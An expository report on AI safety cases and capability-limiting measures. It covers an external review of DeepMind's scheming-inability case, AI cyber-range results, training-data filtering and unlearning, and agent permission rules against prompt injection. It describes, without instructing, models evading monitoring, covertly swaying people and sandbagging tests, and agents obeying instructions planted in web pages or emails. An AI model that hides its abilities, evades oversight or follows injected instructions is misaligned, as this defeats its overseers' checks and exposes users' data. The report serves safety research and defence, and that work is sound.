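In April 2026, six outside reviewers published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), after each spending about a day a week on the review for three months. They praised DeepMind for publishing a clear argument and its tests, but judged that the case had important gaps as a basis for deciding whether to deploy a model. DeepMind's documents left it unclear whether the company had used the case that way or regarded it as research. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a public summary of the model and its tests, does cite the case.

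Some objections concerned what the tests covered. In nine of the 11 awareness tasks, the model had to notice that it could not finish its work without changing a settings file, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests instead of 11. A model could also fail a task because it used its tools badly or gave up too soon. Each task took place in a single session, so the tests could miss awareness that a model builds up over many conversations.

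The reviewers found only two of the five stealth tasks strongly relevant. One required the model to hide the traces of its actions and the other to avoid a monitoring system. Two others counted weakly against DeepMind's conclusion. In one, models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without detection. Overall, the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro was bad at these tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the stealth and awareness that would matter in use.

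DeepMind had acknowledged that models might underperform on purpose (sandbagging), but the reviewers objected that it had not ruled this out or estimated how much sandbagging would change the results. They also saw circular reasoning in the argument. A model needs some awareness to recognise a test and fail it on purpose, so developers cannot fully trust a test of awareness unless they already know that the model has little of it.

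The reviewers judged each test by asking how much more likely its result would be if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false. They declined to put numbers on this because the estimates would be too subjective, but an invented example shows the effect of sandbagging, or failing on purpose. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has dangerous awareness. A model without it fails the tests 95% of the time, and a model that has it and does its best fails 10% of the time. A failed test reduces the chance of dangerous awareness from 20% to about 3%. If a model with dangerous awareness would fail on purpose half the time and do its best otherwise, the same result reduces the chance only to about 13%.

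### Whether the missing capabilities are necessary

The reviewers' most serious objection was to the first premise, that severe harm requires stealth and awareness, because if it is false, better tests for them cannot repair the argument. The reviewers gave two examples of a single faulty change passing a company's ordinary checks. In July 2024, an update by the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in the UK alone. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million.

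CrowdStrike is the stronger example because Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' threshold for severe harm ($1 billion, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties). Both failures were accidental, whereas DeepMind's argument mainly concerns deliberate, covert action. They are still relevant because nobody had to be exceptionally good at hiding either fault, and a company that misses an accidental fault might also miss a deliberate one that looks the same.

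How much this matters depends on which claim DeepMind intended. Most of its paper discusses severe harm through scheming, but the claim in the diagram of the argument is that the model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned. The reviewers took this broader wording to be intentional. Accidents directly contradict the reasoning behind the broader claim, but the narrower claim about scheming can still hold if DeepMind's oversight is better than CrowdStrike's was. The reviewers found no detailed description of that oversight in the paper.

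They also described three ways in which an employee's mistake could let an AI cause severe harm.

| Mistake | Capabilities the AI needs | Merely helpful |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher tests an AI agent in an environment with excessive access | Cybersecurity and long-term planning | Awareness, stealth and persuasion |
| An engineer gives a coding assistant broad access, and a colleague approves its work without noticing a fault | Writing and changing code | Awareness, stealth and persuasion |
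| A security engineer hurriedly adopts an AI's repair to widely used software | Cybersecurity, and writing and changing code | Awareness, stealth and persuasion |

Each of these three routes requires its own set of capabilities, but none requires stealth or awareness. DeepMind could therefore show that a model lacked both without ruling out any of the routes.

People can also supply part of what a model lacks. An employee might describe the company's systems in a prompt, so the model would not have to work them out itself. Software that links many small actions might cause harm even though no single action looks suspicious, which would reduce the need for stealth. The reviewers therefore recommended changing "or" to "and" in the second premise, so that DeepMind would have to show that the model lacked both capabilities. This standard is harder to meet, and it would not address harms that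 require neither capability.

Some of the criticism applies to almost any safety case for a leading AI model. The reviewers note that engineers of other systems that could cause severe harm typically have to show a failure probability of around one in a billion. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about three billion trials without a failure. Tests of a model's behaviour could not meet that standard for either a direct or an indirect inability argument, so developers would also need other kinds of evidence.

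DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft. It does not appear to have published a reply. It had already listed several of the same weaknesses, including sandbagging, unreliable human comparisons and the risk that an AI could act too fast for people to stop it. The disagreement is therefore partly about how many known weaknesses a safety case can leave unresolved.

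### An attempt to reuse the argument

In August 2026, Barrett and Bloomfield returned to DeepMind's case with a different group of colleagues in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. They imagined a robotics company, RobotCorp, that wanted to write software with a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5. RobotCorp's robots work beside people, so faulty software could injure someone. The researchers tried to use DeepMind's argument as one part of RobotCorp's own safety case.

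DeepMind's safety case did not transfer well to RobotCorp. It assumed oversight inside Google, and RobotCorp would acquire the model without that oversight. It also addressed losses that the researchers took to mean more than $1 billion, while RobotCorp wanted to keep losses below $10 million. A model that could not cause $1 billion in losses could still cause enough damage to ruin a smaller company.

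Barrett and colleagues concluded that DeepMind's argument was arguably not an inability argument, because it depended on people watching the model. Goemans and colleagues define an inability argument as one that should hold without any safeguards. If the model would be dangerous without supervision, it has the necessary capabilities and the supervision prevents the harm.

The researchers kept DeepMind's argument in their draft as extra support for a case that relied mainly on RobotCorp's own safeguards. They listed 18 challenges to the draft, 11 of them about the inability part. They saw "a strong case for removing the inability related branch" and said a future version would remove it. Keeping the argument was also inconsistent, because they called it flawed elsewhere in the same document.

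This single exercise used an imaginary company and shares two researchers with the April review, so it provides little independent confirmation of that review. It does illustrate how a weak extra argument, although it doesn't make the robots more dangerous, may persuade managers to accept weaker safeguards than they otherwise would. Barrett and colleagues say that a genuine inability argument would be very useful to companies that build products on other developers' models, because it would hold wherever they used the model, but they expect such arguments to stop being viable for the most capable systems.

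### How inability arguments expire

AISI's tests on simulated company networks show how quickly a missing capability can appear. One network, The Last Ones, represents a small company with weak defences. In April 2026, AISI reported that a model had completed the whole 32-step attack on it for the first time. AISI then built harder networks, including Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models solved this network.

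| Reported | Network | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 of 32 steps on average |
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 22 of 32 steps on average; complete in 3 of 10 attempts |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | Never complete |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Complete in every finished run |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | Complete in every finished run |

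GPT-6.2 Astra had 12 runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which is the right way to test a claim that a model lacks a capability, but the results do not show what an ordinary user could do. The network had no active defenders, and a setup mistake gave the models some extra access at the start. Even so, the models found routes that nobody had planned.

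A developer could have used GPT-5.6 Sol's failures as evidence for a direct inability argument about that model. The argument would not have applied to GPT-6 Astra, which came from the same company.

Steady progress on the parts can produce a sudden rise in complete successes, as with the virus protocols that Anthropic graded. If all 32 steps of an attack were equally hard and independent, raising a model's reliability at each step from 87% to 96% would raise its completion rate from about 1% to about 27%. A direct test that records only complete attacks would give little warning of this rise, but counting completed steps would show progress earlier. Measuring the parts is therefore useful even to a developer that prefers direct arguments.

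A developer has to abandon an inability argument once it can no longer show that the capability is absent, even if no one has shown that it is present. In August 2026, OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out Critical capability level" for its forthcoming Astra model. A model reaches that level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI could no longer rely on the model's limits, so it tested its safeguards more heavily.

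### Low risk because of limited ability

Anthropic's argument about misalignment also relies partly on missing capabilities. Its first main claim in the misalignment section of its *Risk Report* (August 2026) is that its models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". Other claims concern the models' goals and the company's safeguards. Anthropic acknowledges that covert abilities may be stronger than it believes and may change suddenly as models grow.

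Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed the argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low as of July 2026, as the company had said. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

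Jurkovic and colleagues based this fairly brief review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. If Jurkovic and colleagues are right, the conclusion applies to the models of July 2026 and gives little reassurance about more capable ones. The risk could rise with the next model even if its training and safeguards were just as good.

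Developers may also notice a new capability too late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive private data, concerns AI that speeds up AI research. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review appeared in November, almost four months later.

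DeepMind's safety case had a similar problem with timing. It was meant to cover Gemini 2.5 Pro's immediate successors for four months, but the external review came out 11 months after the case. The work itself had taken three months. If reviews take that long, outsiders may still be checking a safety case when it expires.

Developers can allow for this by setting thresholds well below the dangerous level. If a model's ability is one eighth of that level and ability doubles every four months, the developer has a year before a new model reaches it. If the tests missed half of the model's true ability, the developer has only eight months. Better tools and prompts can also shrink this margin without new training, so even an old model's test results can go out of date. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers treat results as valid for a limited time and decide in advance when to test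 again.

The April reviewers wanted developers to specify which events would end a safety case early, such as a model update, a sudden gain in ability or a wider release. They also pointed out that developers are deliberately building many of the abilities whose absence these safety cases depend on. Situational awareness helps an AI agent do its job, planning helps it finish long tasks, and an understanding of other people makes it a better assistant. A developer would have to keep such an ability out on purpose and accept a less useful model.

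## Experiments on removing one capability from a model

Developers who want to remove a capability from a model mostly filter its training data or use unlearning. They then measure how badly the model does on the unwanted subject and how well it still does on everything else. Some also measure how much effort it takes to undo the removal.

### Filtering the training data

Filtering changes a model's training data but not its training method. The developer scores each document for hazardous content, discards those with high scores and trains a new model on the rest. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on knowledge related to biological threats. They trained several language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

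The stricter filter discarded any document containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. In a more lenient version, a small language model checked the flagged documents in the final stage and restored almost half of them. The check took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

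The result was hard to measure because always picking the longest of the four answers on the standard public test scores 46%, far more than the 25% expected from guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model never sees the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. They found no loss in the filtered models' general knowledge, common sense or reading.

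Anthropic ran a similar experiment on material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) reported that filtering lowered a model's accuracy on hazardous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing would score 25%, the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing (2.9 of 8.7 percentage points). The model did not get significantly worse at anything else they tested, but more aggressive filters did make it worse, mainly at chemistry and biology. The effect of a given filter was also hard to predict. The classifier that best recognised artificial examples of hazardous text did not help with real training data, and adding it to one that needed less compute slightly raised the model's score on the hazardous questions.

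Both experiments used models with limited knowledge. Even without filtering, O'Brien's model scored only about 50% on the public test. A more capable model might infer the missing material from what remained, which would make filtering less effective as models grow.

Results from 2026 point the other way, at least for models with up to a few billion parameters. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, from models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. Their most effective filter blanked out medical words and phrases in the training documents and kept the rest. The largest model trained this way predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 as much computing. Discarding whole documents was less effective, producing a model that matched an ordinary one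 trained with about 1/30 as much computing.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) also found in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* that filtering became more effective as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They suggest that a small model learns mostly general patterns of language, which it can get from any text, while a larger one also learns details found only in specialist text. They do not know whether the trend continues in the much larger models that leading companies sell.

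Filtering may remove knowledge that a model needs in order to recognize and refuse questions about a subject. Rathi and Radford found that this depended on the filter. After refusal training, models trained without medical words refused medical questions twice as often as unfiltered models did, and still answered other questions. Models trained without entire medical documents refused non-medical questions almost as often as medical ones. A developer can therefore combine removal with a gate, but a crude filter may make the gate less accurate.

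### Erasing knowledge afterwards

Unlearning changes the weights of a finished model, which avoids the expense of training a new one. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, review the main methods. The simplest, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training in reverse. A model normally learns by reducing its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text:

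L = −E[log M(y | x)]

Here M(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to the correct continuation y of text x, and E is the average over all the texts. Gradient ascent increases L on the texts the developer wants the model to forget. Another method scrambles the model's internal representation of the unwanted subject.

Gradient ascent can also damage unrelated abilities, so developers often combine it with ordinary training on other text. Repeated unlearning makes the damage worse, because each round starts with a model that earlier rounds have weakened. Barez and colleagues also warn that unlearning can create blind spots. For example, a model that has lost its detailed knowledge of security flaws may fail to detect and avoid similar ones.

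Erasing knowledge can work as well as filtering on ordinary tests. O'Brien and colleagues compared their filters with circuit breaking, which tries to scramble a model's processing of hazardous text. Circuit breaking did better on the multiple-choice questions and slightly worse on the version that hid the options. Both methods had a similarly small effect on general ability. But the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much tampering. The knowledge suppressed by circuit breaking could also return when nobody was trying to restore it, which did not happen with the filtered models.

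### Removable modules

Filtering produces a model with a fixed set of abilities, so a company that wanted to offer virology to some customers but not others would have to train two models. Roland and colleagues tried to avoid this by adding a small module to each layer of a model for every sensitive subject. When the model trains on a virology paper, the virology modules always learn from it, while the shared parts learn from it only some of the time. The operator can later delete the virology modules, which removes most of the specialist knowledge.

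The researchers tested this on an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering the subject out of the training data, with little loss elsewhere. It worked better than filtering when half the training data had no subject labels. In that test, filtered models were as good at the subjects meant to be removed as an ordinary model that had completed 85% of its training, while the modular model was as good as one that had completed 60%. The researchers think that once a module has specialised in a subject, it also absorbs much of what the model learns from unlabelled text on that subject.

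Four modules can each be on or off, so one training run yields 16 versions of the model. A company could block a combination, such as virology and cybersecurity, by withholding the four versions that contain both and offering the other 12. But a customer with access to two versions could use one after the other, so the company would also need to control which versions each customer could use. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the results as preliminary and says that none of Anthropic's production models use the method.

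### Viral data and the cost to research

Developers of biological models have used filtering too. Evo 2 was trained on about 9 trillion base pairs of DNA from across the tree of life, but its developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi. NVIDIA, which helped develop Evo 2, lists this exclusion as the model's safety measure. According to *The time window before biological AI spreads*, a commentary on governing such models, the exclusion made Evo 2 worse at modelling and making predictions about human viruses.

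In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested filtering by training matching models with and without viral proteins. One task was to predict how mutations affect a protein. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered models improved at this task 99% as much as the unfiltered ones on non-viral proteins, but only 36% as much on viral proteins. The 36% figure is uncertain (95% interval: 13% to 60%), and most of the difference came from one family of viruses.

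A narrow filter raised the models' loss on viral proteins by more than half as much as a broad one. In models with 650 million parameters, leaving out the proteins of viruses that infect humans (0.11% of the data) increased this loss by 0.102. Leaving out all viral proteins and their close relatives (4.8% of the data) increased it by 0.161. The broad filter removed 42 times as much data for 1.6 times the effect. It did almost no harm to performance on non-viral proteins, so the additional harm from using it would fall mainly on people who study other viruses.

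In these experiments, a drop in performance counts as success, but it also makes the model less useful to virologists. Someone who wants to predict how a virus will mutate, in order to design a vaccine, needs the same ability as someone who intends harm. Removal affects everyone who needs the removed knowledge equally, so its Targetedness Ratio within that group is about 1. A gate can do better if the developer can distinguish legitimate users from malicious ones, for example by checking researchers' credentials.

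*ViroBench* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence of how much virologists may lose. Ye, Hu and colleagues tested 66 models of genetic sequences on tasks involving viruses and found that variety in the training data mattered more than model size. A small model they retrained on more diverse data performed 67.5% better than the original. But they did not test deliberately excluding data, and neither they nor Maiwald and colleagues measured effects on research itself, such as a delay in developing a vaccine.

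### How long removal lasts

Maiwald and colleagues found that restoring a filtered protein model to the level of an unfiltered one cost less than $80 in computing, even for the largest model they tested. The cost rose with model size, so it might become a real obstacle for much larger models. They estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 in computing. O'Brien and colleagues had themselves acknowledged that the filter's resistance to being undone was modest in absolute terms, but they thought other expenses, including expert input, could reach tens of thousands of dollars. Maiwald and colleagues expect these expenses to matter less for protein models.

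In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make filtering harder to undo. They removed the fifth of the training text with the most medical content. Then, once every 50 training steps, they used some of the removed documents to make the model worse at predicting medical text. In a model with about a billion parameters, restoring performance on medical text took 20 times as much computing as it did with filtering alone, but that was only about 0.01% of the computing used to train the model. With longer tampering, the method also lost its advantage over blanking out individual words when the model was tested on medical questions.

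| Study | Subject removed | Reported durability |
|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Biology related to threats | Filtering withstood more than 10 times as much tampering as circuit breaking |
| Rathi and Radford | Medicine | Compared with unlearning, document filtering took 1.5 times as much effort to undo and blanking out words took 13 times as much |
| Roland and colleagues | Four specialist subjects | Filtering and removable modules lasted about equally well; most of the effect of unlearning disappeared |
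| Maiwald and colleagues | Viral proteins | Undoing filtering took less than $80 of computing |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Medicine | Filtering with suppression took 20 times as much effort to undo as filtering alone |

The 2026 results support O'Brien's finding that filtering outlasts unlearning, but the advantage ranges from 1.5-fold to more than tenfold, depending on the methods compared. The results also weaken the case for calling either filtering or unlearning permanent.

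In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, the extra durability came with higher loss on test questions. The next table gives the increase for their largest model, compared with a model trained on all the data.

| Questions | Filtering alone | Filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 1.27 | 4.09 |
| Biology | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| General knowledge | 0.03 | 0.16 |

Compared with filtering alone, suppression tripled the damage to the model's knowledge of medicine and increased the damage to its knowledge of biology by about a third, so it was better targeted. The damage to biology was still much greater than the damage to general knowledge, because biology overlaps with medicine.

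### Harmful abilities from harmless knowledge

A filter checks documents one at a time, but a capability may depend on many documents that each look harmless. Barez and colleagues distinguish knowledge, such as a fact, from capabilities, which arise when a model combines many pieces of knowledge. For example, a model that has forgotten how to exploit security flaws might work it out again from basic programming concepts. In Spera's notation, removing a capability u from a model's starting set A achieves nothing if the model can regain u from what remains, that is, if u is still in cl(A without u). The developer would then also have to remove something u can be rebuilt from, such as basic programming, which has far more legitimate uses than exploiting security flaws.

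*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether unsafe capabilities emerge in practice from data that a filter has approved. Some findings suggest that they might. Rathi and Radford point out that GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, learned basic French from the occasional French phrases in them. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that image generators trained without any flagged images still produced unsafe pictures 16.6% of the time, and 23.1% when the filtered images came from the web. The filter may have missed some unsafe images, so these figures do not prove that the generators learned to make unsafe pictures from safe ones.

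The filtered protein models improved on viral mutations even though their training data contained no viral proteins, so harmless data taught them part of the unwanted skill. But when Maiwald and colleagues removed only some families of viruses, the models mostly got worse at those families and not at others, which suggests that their ability to model a family depended largely on having seen it.

Filters seem to work best against specialised facts. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is why filtering has worked for scientific knowledge but not for tendencies such as toxic language, which do not depend on precise knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds filtering more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. This limits which capability in a dangerous combination a developer can remove. Virology should be easier to filter out than planning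 or persuasion, because much of it is in documents that a classifier can recognise, while people show how they plan and persuade in almost everything they write.

### Information from outside the model

Missing knowledge matters less if someone can give it to the model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biology related to threats and asked models each one with and without a passage containing the answer. With the passage, the filtered models did well. Filtering had removed facts from the models but left their ability to read and use new information. A search tool can supply such passages automatically and so substitute for the missing knowledge. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of safety methods, gives this as a reason why changes to training alone cannot guarantee safety.

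Circuit breaking did better on this test, because it impaired the models' use of hazardous information even when the prompt contained the answer. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend combining it with filtering. The combination resisted more kinds of attack than either method alone, but no defence they tried withstood their most demanding test.

O'Brien and colleagues add that if a model can find something with a search tool, a person could find it too, so the model may provide little uplift. Zhang's trial is consistent with this, since AI did not help novices once both groups had the relevant scientific paper. But a novice may not understand a technical paper they find, and a capable model can explain it and connect it to others. O'Brien has warned in an online post that aggressive filtering "won't hold up as model capabilities improve".

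A company that runs its own model can use this weakness to its advantage. It could filter the model and keep the sensitive knowledge in a separate database, which the model could consult only when working for trusted users. This would be a combination gate, because the company would decide who could use the model's reasoning together with the database's facts.

### Downloadable models

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and run the model on their own computers. The developer cannot see what users ask, suspend their accounts or recall the copies, and users can leave out any monitoring software that comes with the model. The developer therefore cannot run a combination gate, but a removed capability stays removed until someone restores it. Roland and colleagues suggest that developers could delete the sensitive modules before publishing a model.

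Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI filtered the training data of its downloadable model for harmful content, especially hazardous knowledge about biosecurity. Stella Biderman, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about such work. Other developers have so far filtered for other kinds of content. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for sexual content and personal data, and plans to add detection tailored to individual harms.

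Removing a capability from a downloadable model also takes it away from researchers who need it, and the developer cannot restore it for them alone. A company that hosts its model can give approved researchers a version that still has the capability.

Even a removal that costs less than $100 to undo adds a step to the chain, which hinders weak actors far more than powerful ones, as in Sandberg and Nelson's model. This benefit would end once one person restored the capability and published the result, because nobody else would have to repeat the work.

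## Rules that stop an AI agent holding three permissions at once

An AI agent is a model that uses tools to act on someone's behalf. Its operator can easily withdraw or restore a permission without retraining the model, so permissions are a convenient place to block dangerous combinations. The clearest working example is a rule against giving an agent three particular permissions together. The rule is usually meant to prevent data theft or an unwanted action, such as sending an email the user never intended to send, rather than a catastrophe.

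### The lethal trifecta

The rule exists because of a weakness called *prompt injection*. A language model receives its user's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell which parts to obey. If someone plants an instruction in a web page, an agent that reads the page may carry it out. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, describes the conditions under which this lets an attacker steal data. Willison, a software developer who coined the term prompt injection, lists three:

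- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control
- the ability to communicate externally

The theft requires all three permissions. An agent without access to private data has nothing for an attacker to steal, one that reads only trusted content never receives the attacker's instruction, and one that cannot communicate externally cannot send the data out.

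Willison names 17 products in which this kind of attack had worked, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The companies fixed almost all of these flaws promptly, usually by closing the route through which data could leave. The products could still read private files and untrusted text.

Users who assemble their own agents do not get this protection. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools, makes it easy to combine tools from different companies, none of which sees the whole set. Willison therefore advises users to avoid granting an agent all three permissions at once.

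The alternative is to detect malicious instructions, and some companies sell filters that they say catch 95% of attacks. Willison calls that a failing grade in web security, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 5% chance of getting through, 14 attempts would give an attacker a better than even chance of success. An agent with no way to communicate externally could not send private data to the attacker even if a malicious instruction got through.

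Real attackers also learn from their failures. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) describes a study in which 14 researchers attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, adjusting their attacks as they went. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the developers of most had originally reported attack success rates near zero. People in an online competition with a $20,000 prize fund defeated all 12. The weakness was still present in September 2026, when *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a researcher had tricked Anthropic's coding agent into running an attacker's code up to 80% of the time. Anthropic replied that the agent was working as designed.

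### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the trifecta into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally

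To "change state" is to alter something, for example by deleting a file or making a payment. A session lasts until the agent starts again with a fresh context window, which is the text available to the model. The rule restricts only the combination of all three properties. If a task needs all three in one session, a person or some other reliable check must approve what the agent does.

Meta credits both Willison's trifecta and an earlier "Rule Of 2" from Google's Chrome team, which Willison describes as guidance for writing code that handles untrustworthy inputs. Willison welcomed Meta's addition of "change state" because the trifecta covers only data theft. An agent that obeys a planted instruction to delete its user's files does serious damage without sending any data out.

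Meta illustrates the rule with an email assistant that receives a spam message containing instructions to collect the contents of the user's inbox and forward them to the attacker. The developer can stop this by restricting any one of the three properties.

| Property restricted | What the developer changes | Why the attack fails |
|---|---|---|
| A | The assistant reads email only from trusted senders | The spam never reaches the model |
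| B | The assistant runs in a test environment without sensitive data | It has nothing important to send |
| C | The assistant writes only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft | The data does not reach the attacker |

The best property to restrict depends on what the agent is for. Meta's travel assistant has to search the web for current information about destinations, which gives it property A, and it needs the customer's private details to make bookings, which gives it property B. The developer must therefore restrict C, and Meta suggests combining two ways of doing so. The assistant asks the customer to confirm every action, such as making a reservation or paying a deposit, and it visits only web addresses that came from trusted sources, never one it composed itself.

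Suppose a hotel review contains a hidden instruction to send the customer's card details to a stranger. The assistant may try to follow it. If it tries to make a payment, the customer sees an unexpected request and can refuse. The limit on web addresses helps prevent a less visible leak, since a request for a web page can itself carry information to whoever runs the site. The customer still gets a working travel assistant, with some extra clicks. But the same review could still lead the assistant to recommend a terrible hotel, and the customer might willingly approve the booking.

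Two of Meta's other examples restrict different properties. A web research assistant can read any site and fill in forms, but its browser has none of the user's saved logins. A coding agent can change a company's live systems, but it reads only material from approved authors.

An agent can also change its permissions partway through a session. In Meta's example, an agent browses the internet, then loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The switch has to be one-way because the agent may already have read a malicious instruction, which stays in its context. Restoring its ability to communicate would then give it all three permissions at once.

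### Combinations of add-on skills

A developer who follows the rule needs to know which properties an agent has, which becomes harder when users install add-ons. *When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measures how often add-ons that are acceptable alone become risky together. It studies "skills" from a public registry called ClawHub. Skills are packages of instructions and code that people share to give AI coding assistants new abilities.

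A scanner searched each skill for signs of eight abilities, such as reading files or sending data over a network. The researchers compared the results with ten forbidden combinations of those abilities. More than half of the skills contained a forbidden combination on their own. The researchers excluded those and examined every pair of the remaining skills.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Skills collected | 1,520 |
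| Skills that passed alone | 651 |
| Possible pairs of those skills | 211,575 |
| Pairs that the scanner flagged | 47,075 (22%) |
| Estimated pairs with a genuine risk | about 8,600 (4%) |

The last two rows differ so much because the scanner was designed to miss as little as possible and raised many false alarms. It could count a skill as using passwords or keys because the skill's description said that none were needed. To correct for this, Wang and colleagues sampled 200 matches between a pair of skills and a forbidden combination. Two language models judged each match, and a person then reviewed all 200. After weighting for how common each combination was, they estimated that 18% of the matches were genuine, with a 95% interval of 11% to 27%.

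The 4% figure also assumes that when one pair matches several forbidden combinations, the matches are either all genuine or all false. Without that assumption, the audit implies only that at most about 7% of pairs are risky. A single human reviewer saw the models' verdicts before deciding and never overruled them when they agreed. This may be because the models were right or because their verdicts influenced the reviewer.

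At a rate of 4% per pair, someone who picked 10 of the 651 skills at random would have, on average, about two risky pairs out of 45. Checking each skill separately would find none of these risky pairs. Wang and colleagues propose checking the whole set whenever a user installs a new skill, and their program does this in less than a thousandth of a second.

When the researchers switched off the part of the scanner that detects outgoing network access, the share of pairs it flagged fell by 92%. This fits Willison's observation that companies usually fix the problem by blocking the route by which data leaves. It also suggests that a gate on outgoing data alone would catch most of what the ten forbidden combinations catch. However, that gate would affect far more people, because the scanner found outgoing network access in 70% of all the skills.

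Having the abilities for an attack does not make a model more willing to carry it out. The researchers gave six models the same harmful request with different skills installed. The models agreed to it in 11 of 18 trials when they had a risky pair of skills and in 17 of 18 when they had none. The models could only answer in text, so the trials measured willingness rather than successful attacks. A combination gate limits what a willing agent can do, whether its training made it willing or someone tricked it.

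The study offers only indirect evidence of how many agents hold all three of Willison's permissions. Its version of the trifecta covers private data and external communication, but not exposure to untrusted content, which depends on what an agent reads. It also assumes all skills share one session with no barriers between them. The results indicate how easily users can combine these capabilities, but the number of agents in use with all three permissions could be much higher or lower.

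### Harmful pairs, overlapping categories and useful agents

Willison likes the Rule of Two but thinks it is too lenient about one pair of permissions. Meta's original diagram labelled every pair "safe", but in a later addition to *New prompt injection papers*, Willison objected that an agent with untrustworthy inputs and the ability to change state can do harm without any private data. For example, instructions on a malicious web page could make such an agent post spam on a public forum. In Spera's terms, the full set of three is then not a minimal unsafe set, because the agent can still do harm after access to private data (B) is removed. Willison added that an exception for this pair would make the rule less simple.

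Meta's definition of B is part of the answer, because it includes sensitive systems as well as private data. If an agent can change only things that don't matter to its user, an attacker gains little by controlling it. But the forum's owner may mind the spam even if the user does not. Meta has since relabelled the pairs "lower risk", and it says the rule does not solve problems such as spam, the agent's own mistakes and misleading answers.

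A single tool can also have more than one of the three properties. An inbox contains private data, and anyone can add untrusted content to it by sending an email. A web browser brings in untrusted content and can send information out. Willison found all three parts of the trifecta in one tool, which could read public messages on the code-hosting site GitHub, open private projects and publish changes. A developer who counted tools instead of properties could miss the risk.

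Some of the rule's boundaries are also unclear. In notes on Meta's post, also titled *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a security blogger asks whether "change state" includes the agent's own internal state. This matters because the rule applies to one session at a time. If an agent can save notes, an instruction it reads today could affect a session next week in which it has different permissions.

The most practical objection is that people often want agents with all three properties. An email assistant is useful because it reads new messages, knows the user's history and sends replies. Meta acknowledges that some popular uses will not fit the rule, such as background tasks where asking for approval is disruptive or ineffective. People who must approve hundreds of actions may also stop reading them. Meta cites blind confirmation as one way a design that satisfies the rule can still fail, so it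 recommends further safeguards.

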